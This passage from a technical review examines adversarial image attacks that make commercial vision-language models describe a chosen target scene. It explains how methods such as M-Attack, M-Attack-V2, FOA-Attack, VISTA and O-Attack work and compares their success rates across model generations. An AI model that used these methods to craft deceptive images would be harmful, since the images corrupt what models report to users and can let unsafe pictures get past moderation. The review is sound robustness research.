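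Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned the generator on smaller datasets, adding two more encoders as surrogates. On a test of whether a sentence fits a picture, the added encoders raised the success rate from 17.5% to 44.8%.

On commercial models, AnyAttack had a success rate of 31% with Gemini 1.5 Flash and 38% with GPT-4o mini, while AttackVLM's was 0% to 2%. Zhang and colleagues showed each model the altered image with the target text, asked whether the text was highly, partially or not relevant, and counted either of the first two answers as a success. Like a leading yes/no question, this test is easier for the attacker than an open request for a description.

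### The 2025 retest

Li and colleagues ran these four attacks and M-Attack on the same 100 image pairs and three commercial models, at a budget of 16/255, and judged the results by their GPTScore rule. The table gives the success rates.

| Attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM (best of three surrogates) | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| AdvDiffVLM | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| SSA-CWA | 9% | 4% | 5% |
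| AnyAttack | 42% | 48% | 23% |
| M-Attack | 95% | 78% | 29% |

AttackVLM scored 2% or less on every model with any of three CLIP encoders as its surrogate. AdvDiffVLM scored 2% on GPT-4o, down from the 37% that Guo and colleagues reported on GPT-4V. The scoring rule can't explain much of that drop, because AdvDiffVLM also scored 2% on KMR-a, the lenient keyword measure, which is close to Guo and colleagues' rule. Most of the drop must come from the change of victim model, the different images or a difference in how the two teams ran the method.

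SSA-CWA's drop is easier to understand. Dong and colleagues counted any wrong description as a success, while Li and colleagues required one that resembled the target. The file-order problem in SSA-CWA's code, described above, might also have lowered its score, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

AdvDiffVLM changed pixel values by 0.064 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other methods could change any single value by at most 0.063. It still almost never succeeded. AnyAttack succeeded on 23% of images with Claude 3.5, close to M-Attack's 29%, but its success depends heavily on how much change is allowed. With a limit of 8/255, it succeeded on 13% of images with GPT-4o, compared with 82% for M-Attack.

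### Why the earlier images failed

Li and colleagues examined the failed images and reported that the perturbation values were spread almost evenly across the permitted range, like uniform random noise. They concluded that the perturbations lacked structure and carried no clear detail from the target image.

The spread of the values can't be the whole explanation, because the values in M-Attack's successful perturbations are spread in much the same way. If values were spread evenly between −16/255 and 16/255, their average size would be 0.031 and their root mean square 0.036. M-Attack's figures are 0.030 and 0.036. SSA-CWA's are 0.059 and 0.060, so nearly all of its values are close to the limit. The arrangement of the changes across the picture is more likely to explain the difference. Li and colleagues' magnified images support this. AttackVLM's perturbations show almost no recognisable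 content, those of SSA-CWA and AnyAttack show rough shapes without detail, and M-Attack's are concentrated towards the centre of the picture and show finer forms.

A second clue is that many failed attacks produce vague answers, such as "blurry" or "abstract". These made up 6% of AttackVLM's failures on GPT-4o, 11% on Claude 3.5 and 45% on Gemini 2.0. For SSA-CWA, the rates were 21%, 29% and 75%. Li and colleagues infer that the victim model detects something unusual in the picture but can't interpret it. AttackVLM's lower rates suggest that its perturbations often had little effect on the victim, which described the source image as usual. SSA-CWA's larger perturbations disturbed the victim's perception more often but seldom conveyed the target.

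Beyond some point, a higher similarity on the surrogate reflects a closer fit to that encoder's peculiarities and poorly predicts success on the victim. Li and colleagues compared several ways of matching the altered image to the target and measured the final similarity on the surrogates and the success rate on the victims. Matching whole image to whole image, as AttackVLM does, gave the highest similarity and the lowest success rate. Image-to-text matching had failed in the same way in 2023, with the best score on the surrogate and the worst transfer. When Li and colleagues computed the similarity on a random crop of the altered image at each step, instead of on the whole image, the similarity of the whole images fell and the success rate rose.

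## Why did matching small crops of the image make attacks transfer?

AttackVLM and M-Attack both maximise a cosine similarity on CLIP encoders within a fixed pixel budget. AttackVLM compares the whole altered image with the target at every step. M-Attack, which Li and colleagues released in March 2025, compares a different random crop of it at each step and averages over three encoders instead of one. With those changes, the success rate on GPT-4o went from 2% to 95%.

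### How M-Attack uses crops

At each step, the attacker picks a random rectangle that covers between half and all of the altered image, enlarges it to full size and passes it through the surrogates. The reference is either the whole target image or a random crop of it. Each step changes only the pixels inside its rectangle, so after 300 steps the perturbation is the sum of many overlapping local changes.

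When the optimiser matches the whole image, it can overfit to the surrogate by spreading a pattern across the picture that moves the embedding only when the encoder sees the whole pattern in exactly that position. Cropping breaks such a pattern. Each enlarged crop has to resemble the target by itself, which favours changes that make part of the picture look like something in the target, so recognisable target detail builds up.

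Li and colleagues want any two crops to overlap, which keeps the added content consistent. They also want each crop to include some area the other lacks, which adds detail. Crops that cover more than half the image always overlap. If the crops are square, the smallest allowed one has sides about 71% as long as the image's, so every crop contains the same central square, about 41% as wide as the image. M-Attack therefore updates the central pixels at every step and the corner pixels much less often, which explains why its perturbations concentrate towards the centre.

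The permitted crop size matters a great deal, as tests on 100 image pairs show.

| Share of the image in each crop | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 40% | 57% | 63% | 0% |
| 10% to 90% | 90% | 81% | 12% |
| 50% to 90% | 95% | 85% | 22% |
| 50% to 100% | 95% | 78% | 26% |

The smallest crops share less of the image from one step to the next, and the attack on Claude 3.5 failed completely when it used them. With 100 images, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

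### What the first results and ablations showed

In its first results at 16/255, M-Attack had success rates of 95% on GPT-4o, 78% on Gemini 2.0 and 29% on Claude 3.5. The Claude 3.5 figure comes from a smaller step size that Li and colleagues chose for that model after comparing several; the standard step size gave 26%. The rates were 95% on GPT-4.5 and 37% on Claude 3.7.

Models that write out their reasoning before they answer resisted the attack no better than ordinary ones. The attack's success rate was 94% on OpenAI's o1, 81% on the reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 and 35% on that of Claude 3.7. Li and colleagues suggest that these models reason only in text and use the same vision components as the ordinary versions. If so, the reasoning starts from an image representation that the attack has already corrupted.

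Li and colleagues tested parts of the method by removing or replacing them. Cropping the source image was essential, while cropping the target made little difference. Using one surrogate instead of three cut the scores by about 40%. When they replaced the crop with other random alterations, rotating or shifting the image worked fairly well, but randomly changing its colours did not. Variety alone therefore isn't enough, and an alteration seems to help when it moves the content or cuts some of it off.

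Li and colleagues also argue theoretically for cropping. Matching pieces of one image to pieces of another can reach a lower alignment cost than matching one vector per image, if some pieces already resemble each other. They take the lower alignment cost to mean a stronger attack, but their own experiment gives reason to doubt this, because whole-image matching brought the images closest together on the surrogates yet transferred worst.

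### Nearly orthogonal gradients

In M-Attack-V2, Zhao and colleagues found that the gradients from two successive crops are nearly orthogonal in the region the crops share, with a cosine similarity of almost zero. This holds even when the crops share most of their pixels, where the gradients would be expected to push those pixels in similar directions. One step therefore gives almost no indication of where the next will push.

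To separate the causes, they held the target fixed and compared the gradients from pairs of random source crops, averaging over 200 runs. They measured overlap as the area the two crops share divided by the total area they cover. The gradient similarity fell below 0.1 once the overlap dropped below 80%, so cropping the source is enough to destabilise the gradient.

The main reason is that a vision transformer cuts the image into patches along a fixed grid, so a small shift changes which pixels each patch contains. Two 224-pixel views offset by 5 pixels to the right and 5 down overlap by about 92%, but with 16-pixel patches about 53% of the shared pixels land in a different grid cell, and all of them change position within a cell. This changes the patch embeddings, the attention between patches, and therefore the gradient for every pixel. The gradients also have a few very large values, so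 a small misalignment can remove most of the agreement between the two views' gradients. ResNet-50, an older type of network that slides small filters across the image, kept a consistent gradient pattern when the crops overlapped heavily.

The second cause is that a new source crop gives another view of the image the attacker is altering, whereas a new target crop changes the reference embedding and therefore the goal of the optimisation. One target crop might contain the main object and the next mostly background. M-Attack crops both images equally aggressively, and with both crops varying, the gradient similarity stayed near zero throughout the optimisation.

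M-Attack still reached 95% on GPT-4o with these gradients, since 300 noisy steps can add up if they share even a weak common direction. Zhao and colleagues therefore keep the random crops and try to estimate that direction better. Their objective is the average loss over all source crops and all reasonable versions of the target. M-Attack estimates this average from one source crop and one target version per step.

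### Averaging several crops

M-Attack-V2 computes gradients for several source crops at each step, normally ten, and averages them. The gradient from crop k can be written as

g_k = μ + ξ_k

where μ is the mean gradient over all possible crops and ξ_k is the part peculiar to crop k. Let σ² be the mean squared length of ξ_k. The error in an average of K gradients is the average of the K peculiar parts. Its squared length expands into K² products. In K of them a part multiplies itself, which gives σ² on average. In the other K(K − 1) two different parts multiply each other, which gives ρσ², where ρ is their mean correlation. Dividing the total by K² gives the variance:

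σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) ρσ²

With K = 10 and ρ = 0.05, the variance is 0.1σ² + 0.9 × 0.05σ² = 0.145σ². This is 14.5% of its single-crop value, and the typical size of the error, its square root, falls to 38%. The correlation of 0.05 is only an illustration. The variance can never drop below ρσ², however many crops the attacker uses. At the same correlation, 40 crops would bring the variance to 7.4% and 100 crops to 6.0%.

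Zhao and colleagues state the formula as an upper bound and define ρ as the average cosine of the angle between two peculiar parts. With this definition, the bound can fail if longer parts tend to have smaller angles between them. The formula is exact if ρ is instead the average dot product of two parts divided by σ².

With M-Attack-V2, the similarity between successive gradients rose from near zero to about 0.2, which is consistent with the simple model. If the parts of the gradients peculiar to each crop were uncorrelated, a similarity of 0.2 between averages of ten crops would imply a similarity of about 0.024 between single crops, which would look like zero on a graph. This is a rough check, because M-Attack-V2 also makes the target more stable.

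The success rate rose with diminishing returns, as the formula predicts. Going from 5 crops to 40 raised it from 62% to 70% on GPT-6 Astra and from 60% to 70% on GPT-6.1 Sol. A less noisy gradient doesn't guarantee transfer, since it could also help the optimiser overfit. It helps here because the attacker averages over crops, and a direction that works in many crops is less likely to depend on one position of the patch grid.

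### A steadier target and momentum

M-Attack-V2 replaces aggressive cropping of the target with two auxiliary target images. The attacker finds them by searching a large photograph collection for images whose CLIP embeddings are close to the target's. At each step, all three images undergo only mild changes, such as a small rotation or a crop that keeps at least 90% of the area. The loss for each source crop is its distance from the target plus 0.3 times its average distance from the auxiliary images, so the attack aims at a small group of images with similar content.

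Zhao and colleagues support this with a bound on how far the reference embedding can drift. If the encoder magnifies any change in its input by at most a factor L, a crop that changes the target image by α on average moves its embedding by at most Lα. For an auxiliary image the limit is Lα′ + d, where α′ is the size of the mild change made to it, much smaller than α, and d is the initial distance between its embedding and the target's. This limit is lower only if the search finds images with embeddings close enough to the target's. Even then, a lower limit doesn't show that the actual drift is smaller, so the evidence for auxiliary targets has to come from the experiments.

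Momentum extends the averaging over time by using a running average of gradients, made up of 90% of the previous average and 10% of the new gradient. If the noise in successive gradients were independent, this would reduce the variance as much as averaging 19 gradients, without any extra backward passes. The real benefit is smaller because older gradients were computed on earlier versions of the image. M-Attack-V2 also divides each pixel's update by a running measure of the size of that pixel's gradients, which keeps the spikes from dominating.

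On Claude 3.7, the full update rule succeeded on 67% of images, momentum with plain sign steps on 57%, and plain sign steps alone on 46%. On GPT-4o, all three scored between 96% and 99%, which is too close to tell them apart.

### How much each component contributes

Zhao and colleagues removed the components in turn, always with the same four surrogates and 100 image pairs. These are the resulting success rates.

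| Version of M-Attack-V2 | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 58% | 68% |
| Without crop averaging | 44% | 57% |
| Without crop averaging or auxiliary targets | 32% | 49% |
| Without momentum | 46% | 70% |

The clearest result in the table is that removing both crop averaging and auxiliary targets lowered attack success by 26 points on Luna and 19 on Astra. The effects of removing single components are less certain, because repeated measurements of the complete attack on Luna ranged from 58% to 76%. That spread is wider than the 14-point drop without crop averaging or the 12-point drop without momentum. On Astra, removing momentum made no detectable difference.

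M-Attack-V2 with 100 steps also beat M-Attack with 500 steps on every victim tested. However, M-Attack-V2 used ten crops per step, or 1,000 in total, against 500 for M-Attack. Running time is a fairer comparison. A version of M-Attack-V2 with two crops per step took 24.1 seconds per image on one GPU, compared with 22.0 for M-Attack, and its success rate was 13 points higher on Claude 3.7 and 6 points higher on GPT-4o. The extra crops add little time because the GPU processes them in parallel. These timings are for two crops per step, though, while the main results use ten.

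The improvement was even larger for source images unlike ordinary photographs. On Claude 3.7, the rate rose from 31% to 83% for chest X-rays and from 48% to 73% for aerial and satellite pictures.

### Matching patches to patches

M-Attack compares one vector per image, normally the class token, which a vision transformer uses to summarise the whole image. The patch vectors hold more detail about where things are. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduced FOA-Attack, which matches both kinds of vector.

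Patch vectors are numerous and repetitive, so FOA-Attack first groups those of each image into three clusters and represents each cluster by its centre. It then decides which clusters of the altered image should move towards which clusters of the target by solving an optimal transport problem. This means finding the matching with the smallest total distance that still gives every target cluster its share of the weight. The distance between two centres is 1 minus their cosine similarity.

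A small example shows why this differs from matching each cluster to its nearest neighbour. Suppose that an altered image has clusters A and B, the target has clusters 1 and 2, and the costs are:

| | Target cluster 1 | Target cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster A | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Cluster B | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Both A and B are closer to cluster 1, so nearest-neighbour matching would ignore cluster 2, which might be half of the target scene. Optimal transport has to give weight to both clusters. The lowest-cost plan pairs A with 1 and B with 2, for an average cost of 0.25, against 0.45 for the reverse. FOA-Attack uses a softened version of the problem that is quick to solve. At its default setting, this version puts 88% of the weight on the lowest-cost pairing and 12% on the reverse.

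FOA-Attack also changes the weight of each surrogate at every step. A surrogate whose loss is falling quickly gets less weight, so the easiest encoder doesn't dominate. If an attack fails, FOA-Attack tries again with five clusters. If failure is judged on the victim model, FOA-Attack gets a second attempt that a single run of M-Attack doesn't.

In the 1,000-pair test by Zhao and colleagues, FOA-Attack beat M-Attack by 4 to 8 points on four commercial models and trailed it by 8 points on GPT-6 Luna. The gain from patch matching and reweighting is modest and depends on the model attacked. M-Attack-V2, which uses the class-token approach, beat both on all five models, although it used an additional surrogate.

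### Changing one object

*V-Attack* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a narrower task. The attacker wants to change one object rather than the whole scene, so that the victim model reports a cat where the picture shows a dog but describes everything else correctly. The paper argues that ordinary patch vectors are poorly suited to this because attention has mixed information from the whole picture into each of them.

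In an attention layer, every patch produces a query, a key and a value. The layer compares queries with keys to decide how much each patch takes from the others, then adds up the values in those proportions. A value is therefore what a patch contributes before that layer mixes it with the rest. Earlier layers have already done some mixing, but in a large CLIP model the last layer's values located objects better than the ordinary patch vectors did. Their highest similarity to the word "dog" was 0.28, compared with 0.22 for the patch vectors, and for "horse" it was 0.33 compared with 0.25. Their similarity maps also followed the animals' outlines more clearly.

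Like M-Attack, V-Attack uses random crops and several surrogates. It selects the patches whose values best match the source word, with a cutoff halfway between the highest and lowest similarity in the image. It then moves only those values away from the source word and towards the target word. Matching images to text transferred poorly in the AttackVLM experiments, which aligned a whole image with a whole caption. V-Attack aligns selected patches with a single concept, which may be a less ambiguous target.

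The attack reportedly improved on earlier ones by 36% on average, across victim models including LLaVA, InternVL and GPT-4o. A language model scored each answer 1 for a complete substitution, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for no change. The earlier attacks were designed to replace whole scenes, so they were at a disadvantage. The result is good evidence that value features help with precise edits, but it doesn't show that they would improve whole-scene attacks.

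### Choosing where to put the perturbation

Random crops favour the centre of the picture whatever it contains. VISTA, the method Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) introduce in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, instead uses a VLM's answers to decide which regions matter. It covers parts of the source image and prompts an open model, Qwen3-VL, to describe the image neutrally, report whether the target is present, and describe what it sees after a prompt that suggests the target. VISTA then gives a larger share of the gradient and pixel budget to the regions where covering changes the answers most. It still optimises the image on surrogates and never queries the commercial victim while making it. A second version puts the questions to the victim instead, using 121 queries per image.

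With 100 image pairs at 16/255, the success rates were as follows.

| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 96% | 81% | 9% |
| FOA-Attack | 92% | 84% | 20% |
| VISTA, questions to Qwen3-VL | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| VISTA, questions to the victim | 97% | 85% | 70% |

The differences on GPT-5 and Gemini are within sampling error, but the gap on Claude is far too large to be due to chance. VISTA uses eight encoders and M-Attack uses three, but this doesn't seem to explain the gap. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy removed the guidance from the version that questions the victim, its success rate on Claude fell from 70% to 19%, about the level of FOA-Attack. The same change lowered the success rate by only 6 points on GPT-5 and 2 on Gemini.

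The guidance seems to sacrifice detail. On GPT-5, M-Attack's images conveyed at least two of three target keywords 63% of the time, against 35% and 39% for the two versions of VISTA. On Gemini, removing the guidance raised this rate from 29% to 55%. In VISTA's experiments, matching crops was enough for the more vulnerable models, but on Claude Sonnet 4.6 the position of the perturbation also mattered. The comparison did not include M-Attack-V2, so it is unknown whether steadier gradients would have closed the gap on Claude without guidance.

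## How often do these attacks fool the frontier models of 2026?

With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the best published attacks make the leading commercial models of 2026 describe the target picture in between half and nearly all attempts. The evidence comes mainly from two teams. Nie and colleagues tested 24 models and counted a similarity score above 0.5 as a success, while Zhao and colleagues tested six newer models with a looser cutoff of 0.3, so the two teams' success rates are not directly comparable.

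### Ten commercial models

O-Attack, by Nie and colleagues, matches several late layers of three CLIP encoders instead of only the last layer. The table gives its success rates on 1,000 image pairs, next to those of M-Attack and M-Attack-V2. The second column lists the model the team actually queried, according to the identifiers in the paper's appendix.

| Label in the paper | Model queried | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | O-Attack |
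|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | Grok 4.1 Fast (see below) | 37.6% | 79.6% | 85.7% |
| GLM-4.6V | GLM-4.6V | 52.2% | 83.0% | 84.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 | Qwen3.5-397B | 40.9% | 77.9% | 83.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8% | 76.4% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 38.2% | 66.7% | 80.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | 49.5% | 67.8% | 79.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 46.5% | 77.2% |
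| Step 3.7 | Step 3.7 Flash | 17.0% | 46.3% | 70.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax M3 | 23.9% | 51.4% | 64.6% |
| MiMo V2.5 | MiMo V2.5 | 31.1% | 59.8% | 62.3% |
| Average of the ten | | 36.2% | 65.5% | 77.1% |
| Seed 2.0 (wider set) | Seed 2.0 Lite | 12.6% | 15.7% | 49.2% |

Some of the labels suggest stronger models than the ones tested. "Gemini 3.1" is a preview of Google's Flash-Lite version, and "Claude 4.6" is Sonnet, not the larger Opus. The results table lists Grok 4.3, but the appendix lists only Grok 4.1 Fast, so it is unclear which produced the 85.7%. M-Attack-V2 also used a fourth CLIP encoder as a surrogate, so O-Attack's lead doesn't come from a larger ensemble.

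O-Attack had the highest success rate on every model. Its lead over M-Attack-V2 was 31 points on GPT-5.4 but less than 3 points on MiMo V2.5 and GLM-4.6V. A model that resists one attack may be resisting only that attack's way of using the surrogates. GPT-5.4, for example, looked fairly robust against M-Attack, which had a 29% success rate, but much less so against O-Attack.

The hardest model to fool was ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite, one of the wider set of 14 models that Nie and colleagues call widely used. Its answers in the paper's appendix suggest that it detects the manipulation more often than the other models do. In three of the six printed examples, it described the picture as composite, glitched or edited, but still named the target's content, such as canal boats or sheep.

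Other models gave mixed descriptions too. When the source image showed a motorboat and the target showed a flock of sheep, several models described sheep inside a red truck or trailer. The scoring rule gives credit for such answers, though a user would notice the difference between a confident false caption and one that describes the picture as surreal.

### The newest models

In October 2026, Zhao and colleagues added results for models released after GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They first tested 100 image pairs, then repeated the test on 1,000 pairs for every model except Claude Sonnet 5.5.

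| Victim | M-Attack, 100 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 100 pairs | M-Attack, 1,000 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 28% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 26% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 32% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 87% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 72% | 88% |

The three OpenAI models are clearly harder to fool than Claude, Grok and Gemini, on which even the older M-Attack works most of the time. M-Attack-V2 still succeeds on about half of the images with Astra and Sol.

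These rates count any answer that shares the target's general theme. An attacker who needs the model to report a whole scene correctly must get it to convey every one of the target's keywords. On OpenAI's models, M-Attack-V2 did this in 20% of cases for Astra, 16% for Sol and 18% for Luna. It did so in nearly half of cases on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Grok 4.7.

Encoder-based attacks can probably fool the GPT-6 models more often than these figures show, because the comparison did not include O-Attack. On GPT-5.4, where M-Attack-V2 also did poorly, O-Attack raised the success rate from 46.5% to 77.2%. Neither paper tests O-Attack on GPT-6.

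### The same attack across generations

M-Attack has been in use since March 2025, so we can follow one attack through several generations of models. The next table combines the original results of Li and colleagues with those of Zhao and colleagues. All the tests used a budget of 16/255, a cutoff of 0.3 and 100 image pairs.

| Vendor | Victim | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 95% | 99% |
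| OpenAI | GPT-5 (low reasoning effort) | 98% | 100% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 | 29% | – |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 | 37% | 67% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 | 78% | – |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 97% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% |

M-Attack's success rate fell by 55 percentage points between GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra but rose by 56 points between Claude 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. OpenAI's models used to be more vulnerable than Anthropic's and are now less so. Google's models stayed about as vulnerable as before, so newer models are not generally more resistant.

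Several things changed between the older and newer tests besides the victim models:

- GPT-4o judged the older models' answers for Zhao and colleagues, and GPT-6.1 Sol judged the newer ones.
- The older models answered at temperature 0, which makes answers nearly repeatable, while the newer ones used default sampling.
- Zhao and colleagues ran the GPT-6 models at low reasoning effort and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with adaptive thinking at low effort.
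- Vendors update the models behind their programming interfaces, and they may resize or compress images before the encoder receives them.

A stricter or more lenient judge would shift all vendors' rates in the same direction, so it can't explain why one vendor's rate fell while the other's rose. The gap between Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also comes from a single set-up with a single judge. The reversal is fairly certain, though the size of each change is not.

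Li and colleagues found that, at a cutoff of 0.5 on 1,000 images, M-Attack succeeded on 61.4% of images with GPT-4o and 5.5% with Claude 3.5. At the same cutoff and sample size, Nie and colleagues measured 29.1% on GPT-5.4 and 42.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two studies used different target images, but in the second the Claude model was easier to fool than the OpenAI model. Together with the 98% success rate on GPT-5, this suggests that OpenAI's models became harder to attack somewhere between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4.

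In one result that doesn't fit the others, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found that M-Attack succeeded on only 9% of images with Claude Sonnet 4.6, even though they used the looser cutoff. They tested 100 images, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 16%, so chance can't explain the difference. FOA-Attack succeeded on 20% of images in their test and 50.2% in Nie and colleagues' test.

The two papers agree more closely on other models. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report a 96% success rate for M-Attack on GPT-5, close to the 98% that Zhao and colleagues found. The papers may disagree on Claude because its answers depend strongly on the size of the perturbation. In tests by Nie and colleagues, M-Attack's success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 4% at 8/255 and 38% at 12/255. If resizing or compression slightly weakened the perturbation in one laboratory, the rate could fall from around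 40% to below 10%. Neither team has tested this explanation.

It is also unknown why the vendors changed places. OpenAI may have trained its models against such images, replaced its vision encoder with one less like CLIP, or changed how it prepares uploaded pictures. Anthropic may have moved to an encoder more like CLIP. The companies have not published enough about their encoders to show which of these changes happened.

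### Do larger models resist better?

GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Astra are OpenAI models of the same generation. OpenAI doesn't publish their sizes, but Astra is the flagship, so Luna is presumably smaller. On the 100-pair test, M-Attack succeeded more often on Astra (40%) than on Luna (24%), but M-Attack-V2 succeeded more often on Luna (76%) than on Astra (60%). Luna's results are unstable, however. When Zhao and colleagues varied M-Attack's step size, its success rate ranged from 21% to 41% on Luna, without any pattern, and from 27% to 37% on Astra.

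The test on 1,000 pairs is more reliable, but it still gives no consistent answer.

| Attack | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 29% | 22% |
| M-Attack | 32% | 28% |
| FOA-Attack | 24% | 36% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 61% | 53% |

Luna is slightly easier to fool with three of the attacks and clearly harder to fool with FOA-Attack. The 12-point difference there is about six standard errors, so it is not sampling noise. If size protected a model, the same model should be harder to fool with all four attacks. GPT-6.1 Sol is within three points of Astra on all four.

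The open models that Nie and colleagues tested allow a rougher comparison over a much wider range of sizes. O-Attack's success rate on the eight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters ranges from 71.4% for Google's Gemma 3 to 95.5% for LLaVA 1.6. Its success rates on Qwen3.5, with 397 billion parameters, and Kimi K2.5, with about a trillion, are 83.2% and 79.7%, well inside that range.

M-Attack's results follow the same pattern, with success rates of 26.6% on Gemma 3, 40.9% on Qwen3.5, 49.5% on Kimi K2.5 and 73.9% on LLaVA 1.6. It even fooled the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 slightly less often than it fooled GPT-5.4. These models also differ in training, age and encoder, so the comparison can't rule out a small effect of size. It does show that a very large model can still be easy to fool. This is unsurprising if almost all the extra parameters are in the language model, as they are in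 Kimi K2.5.

The commercial models were harder to fool on average than the widely used ones, but the gap depended on the attack. M-Attack fooled the commercial models on 36.2% of images and the widely used models on 49.1%, a gap of 13 points. With O-Attack, the rates were 77.1% and 81.7%, a gap of under 5 points. Much of the commercial models' apparent robustness was therefore due to the limits of M-Attack, the earlier attack.

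### Smaller perturbations

The differences between the models are clearer at smaller perturbation budgets. Zhao and colleagues repeated their test at 4/255 and 8/255, and these are the success rates of M-Attack-V2. The figures for 16/255 come from a separate run of the attack and differ from those in the earlier table.

| Victim | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 44% | 68% |
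| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 51% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19% | 49% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 69% | 94% |
| Grok 4.7 | 57% | 98% | 100% |

When each pixel value can change by at most 4/255, or about 1.6% of its range, the attack is weak on every model except Grok 4.7. M-Attack succeeds even less often, at 4% to 9% on the first four models and 24% on Grok. The other attacks in the test never exceeded 5% on any model.

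A ranking of models by robustness is valid only for the perturbation budget at which it was measured. Gemini 3.8 Flash looks almost as vulnerable as Grok at 16/255 but about as resistant as the GPT-6 models at 4/255. Kimi K2.5 varied even more in the tests by Nie and colleagues. Of the six commercial models in their budget comparison, it was the hardest for M-Attack to fool at 8/255, with 2% success, and the easiest at 16/255, with 49.5%.

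O-Attack loses less of its effectiveness at 8/255 than the other attacks. It averages 47.7% on the six models, compared with 33.2% for M-Attack-V2 and 12.2% for M-Attack.

People are less likely to question an image altered with a smaller budget. Zhao and colleagues showed participants 50 images, half of them altered by M-Attack-V2, and asked which ones were altered. The participants identified 42% of the altered images at 16/255 and 27% at 8/255, and wrongly flagged 2% and 7% of the clean ones, respectively. They knew that some images were altered, so an unsuspecting viewer would probably catch fewer. But halving the budget from 16/255 to 8/255 also reduced the attack's success rate on Astra from 68% to 44%.

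### Reasoning effort

The reasoning models of early 2025 resisted M-Attack no better than ordinary ones. Many newer models can vary how much they reason in writing before they answer, but in tests so far, more reasoning has not made them much harder to fool.

Nie and colleagues ran O-Attack's images on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort, from none to extra high. On GPT-5.5, the attack's success rate rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% at high effort. In one example, the model described the source image correctly when it answered directly, but described the target scene when it reasoned first. They conclude that reasoning can amplify the error, but a 6-point rise is weak evidence for that. The rates are whole percentages, which suggests a sample of about 100 images, and the difference would then be smaller than one standard error.

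The GPT-5 results of Zhao and colleagues show no clear direction either.

| Attack | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOA-Attack | 94% | 96% | 96% |
| M-Attack | 98% | 96% | 93% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 100% | 96% | 99% |

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found that VISTA had a success rate of 64% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 without extended thinking and 60% with it. M-Attack's rates were 9% without extended thinking and 10% with it. For both attacks, the difference that extended thinking made could easily have arisen by chance.

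Reasoning about the image has not stopped the attack either. OpenAI's o3 can zoom in on parts of an image as it reasons, but M-Attack-V2 still succeeded against it on 98% of images. In one published example, o3 flagged the centre of the image as uncertain and zoomed in, but its final answer was still close to the attack's target. In tests by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, M-Attack succeeded against o3 on 67% of images and VISTA on 81%. Zooming in sends more of the same altered pixels through the same encoder, which may be why it helps so little.

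### Answering questions and reading text

These attacks can disrupt question answering as well as captioning. In a test by Nie and colleagues on 300 pictures, O-Attack cut average accuracy from 60.7% to 16.1%, with a large drop on all six commercial models.

| Victim | Clean images | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69.6% | 35.9% | 34.2% | 21.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.2% | 16.1% | 10.8% | 7.4% |
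| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.6% | 42.3% | 34.4% | 22.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 45.2% | 22.4% | 21.4% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3.5 | 78.8% | 36.7% | 31.0% | 20.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 57.5% | 22.2% | 13.1% | 10.3% |

Some of these models have surprisingly low accuracy even on clean images. The score measures agreement with short human answers, so a correct reply in different words can lose points. This affects clean and altered images alike, so the drop in accuracy between them is more informative than the absolute figures.

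M-Attack planted the target scene in only about 40% of captions on the same six models, but it halved their average accuracy, to 29.3%. M-Attack-V2 planted its target on 69% of images and lowered accuracy only a little further, to 24.1%. The weaker attacks therefore harm honest users more than their targeted success rates suggest. The same loss of perception also lets unsafe pictures past models that moderate content.

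Making a model read particular words seems to be much harder. In *Transferable Visual Adversarial Attacks for Proprietary Multimodal Large Language Models*, a 2025 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Hu, Yu and colleagues attacked both captioning and text recognition. They also proposed testing attacks with open-ended question answering, since most earlier evaluations had used only simple classification or short captions.

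| Task | Budget | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
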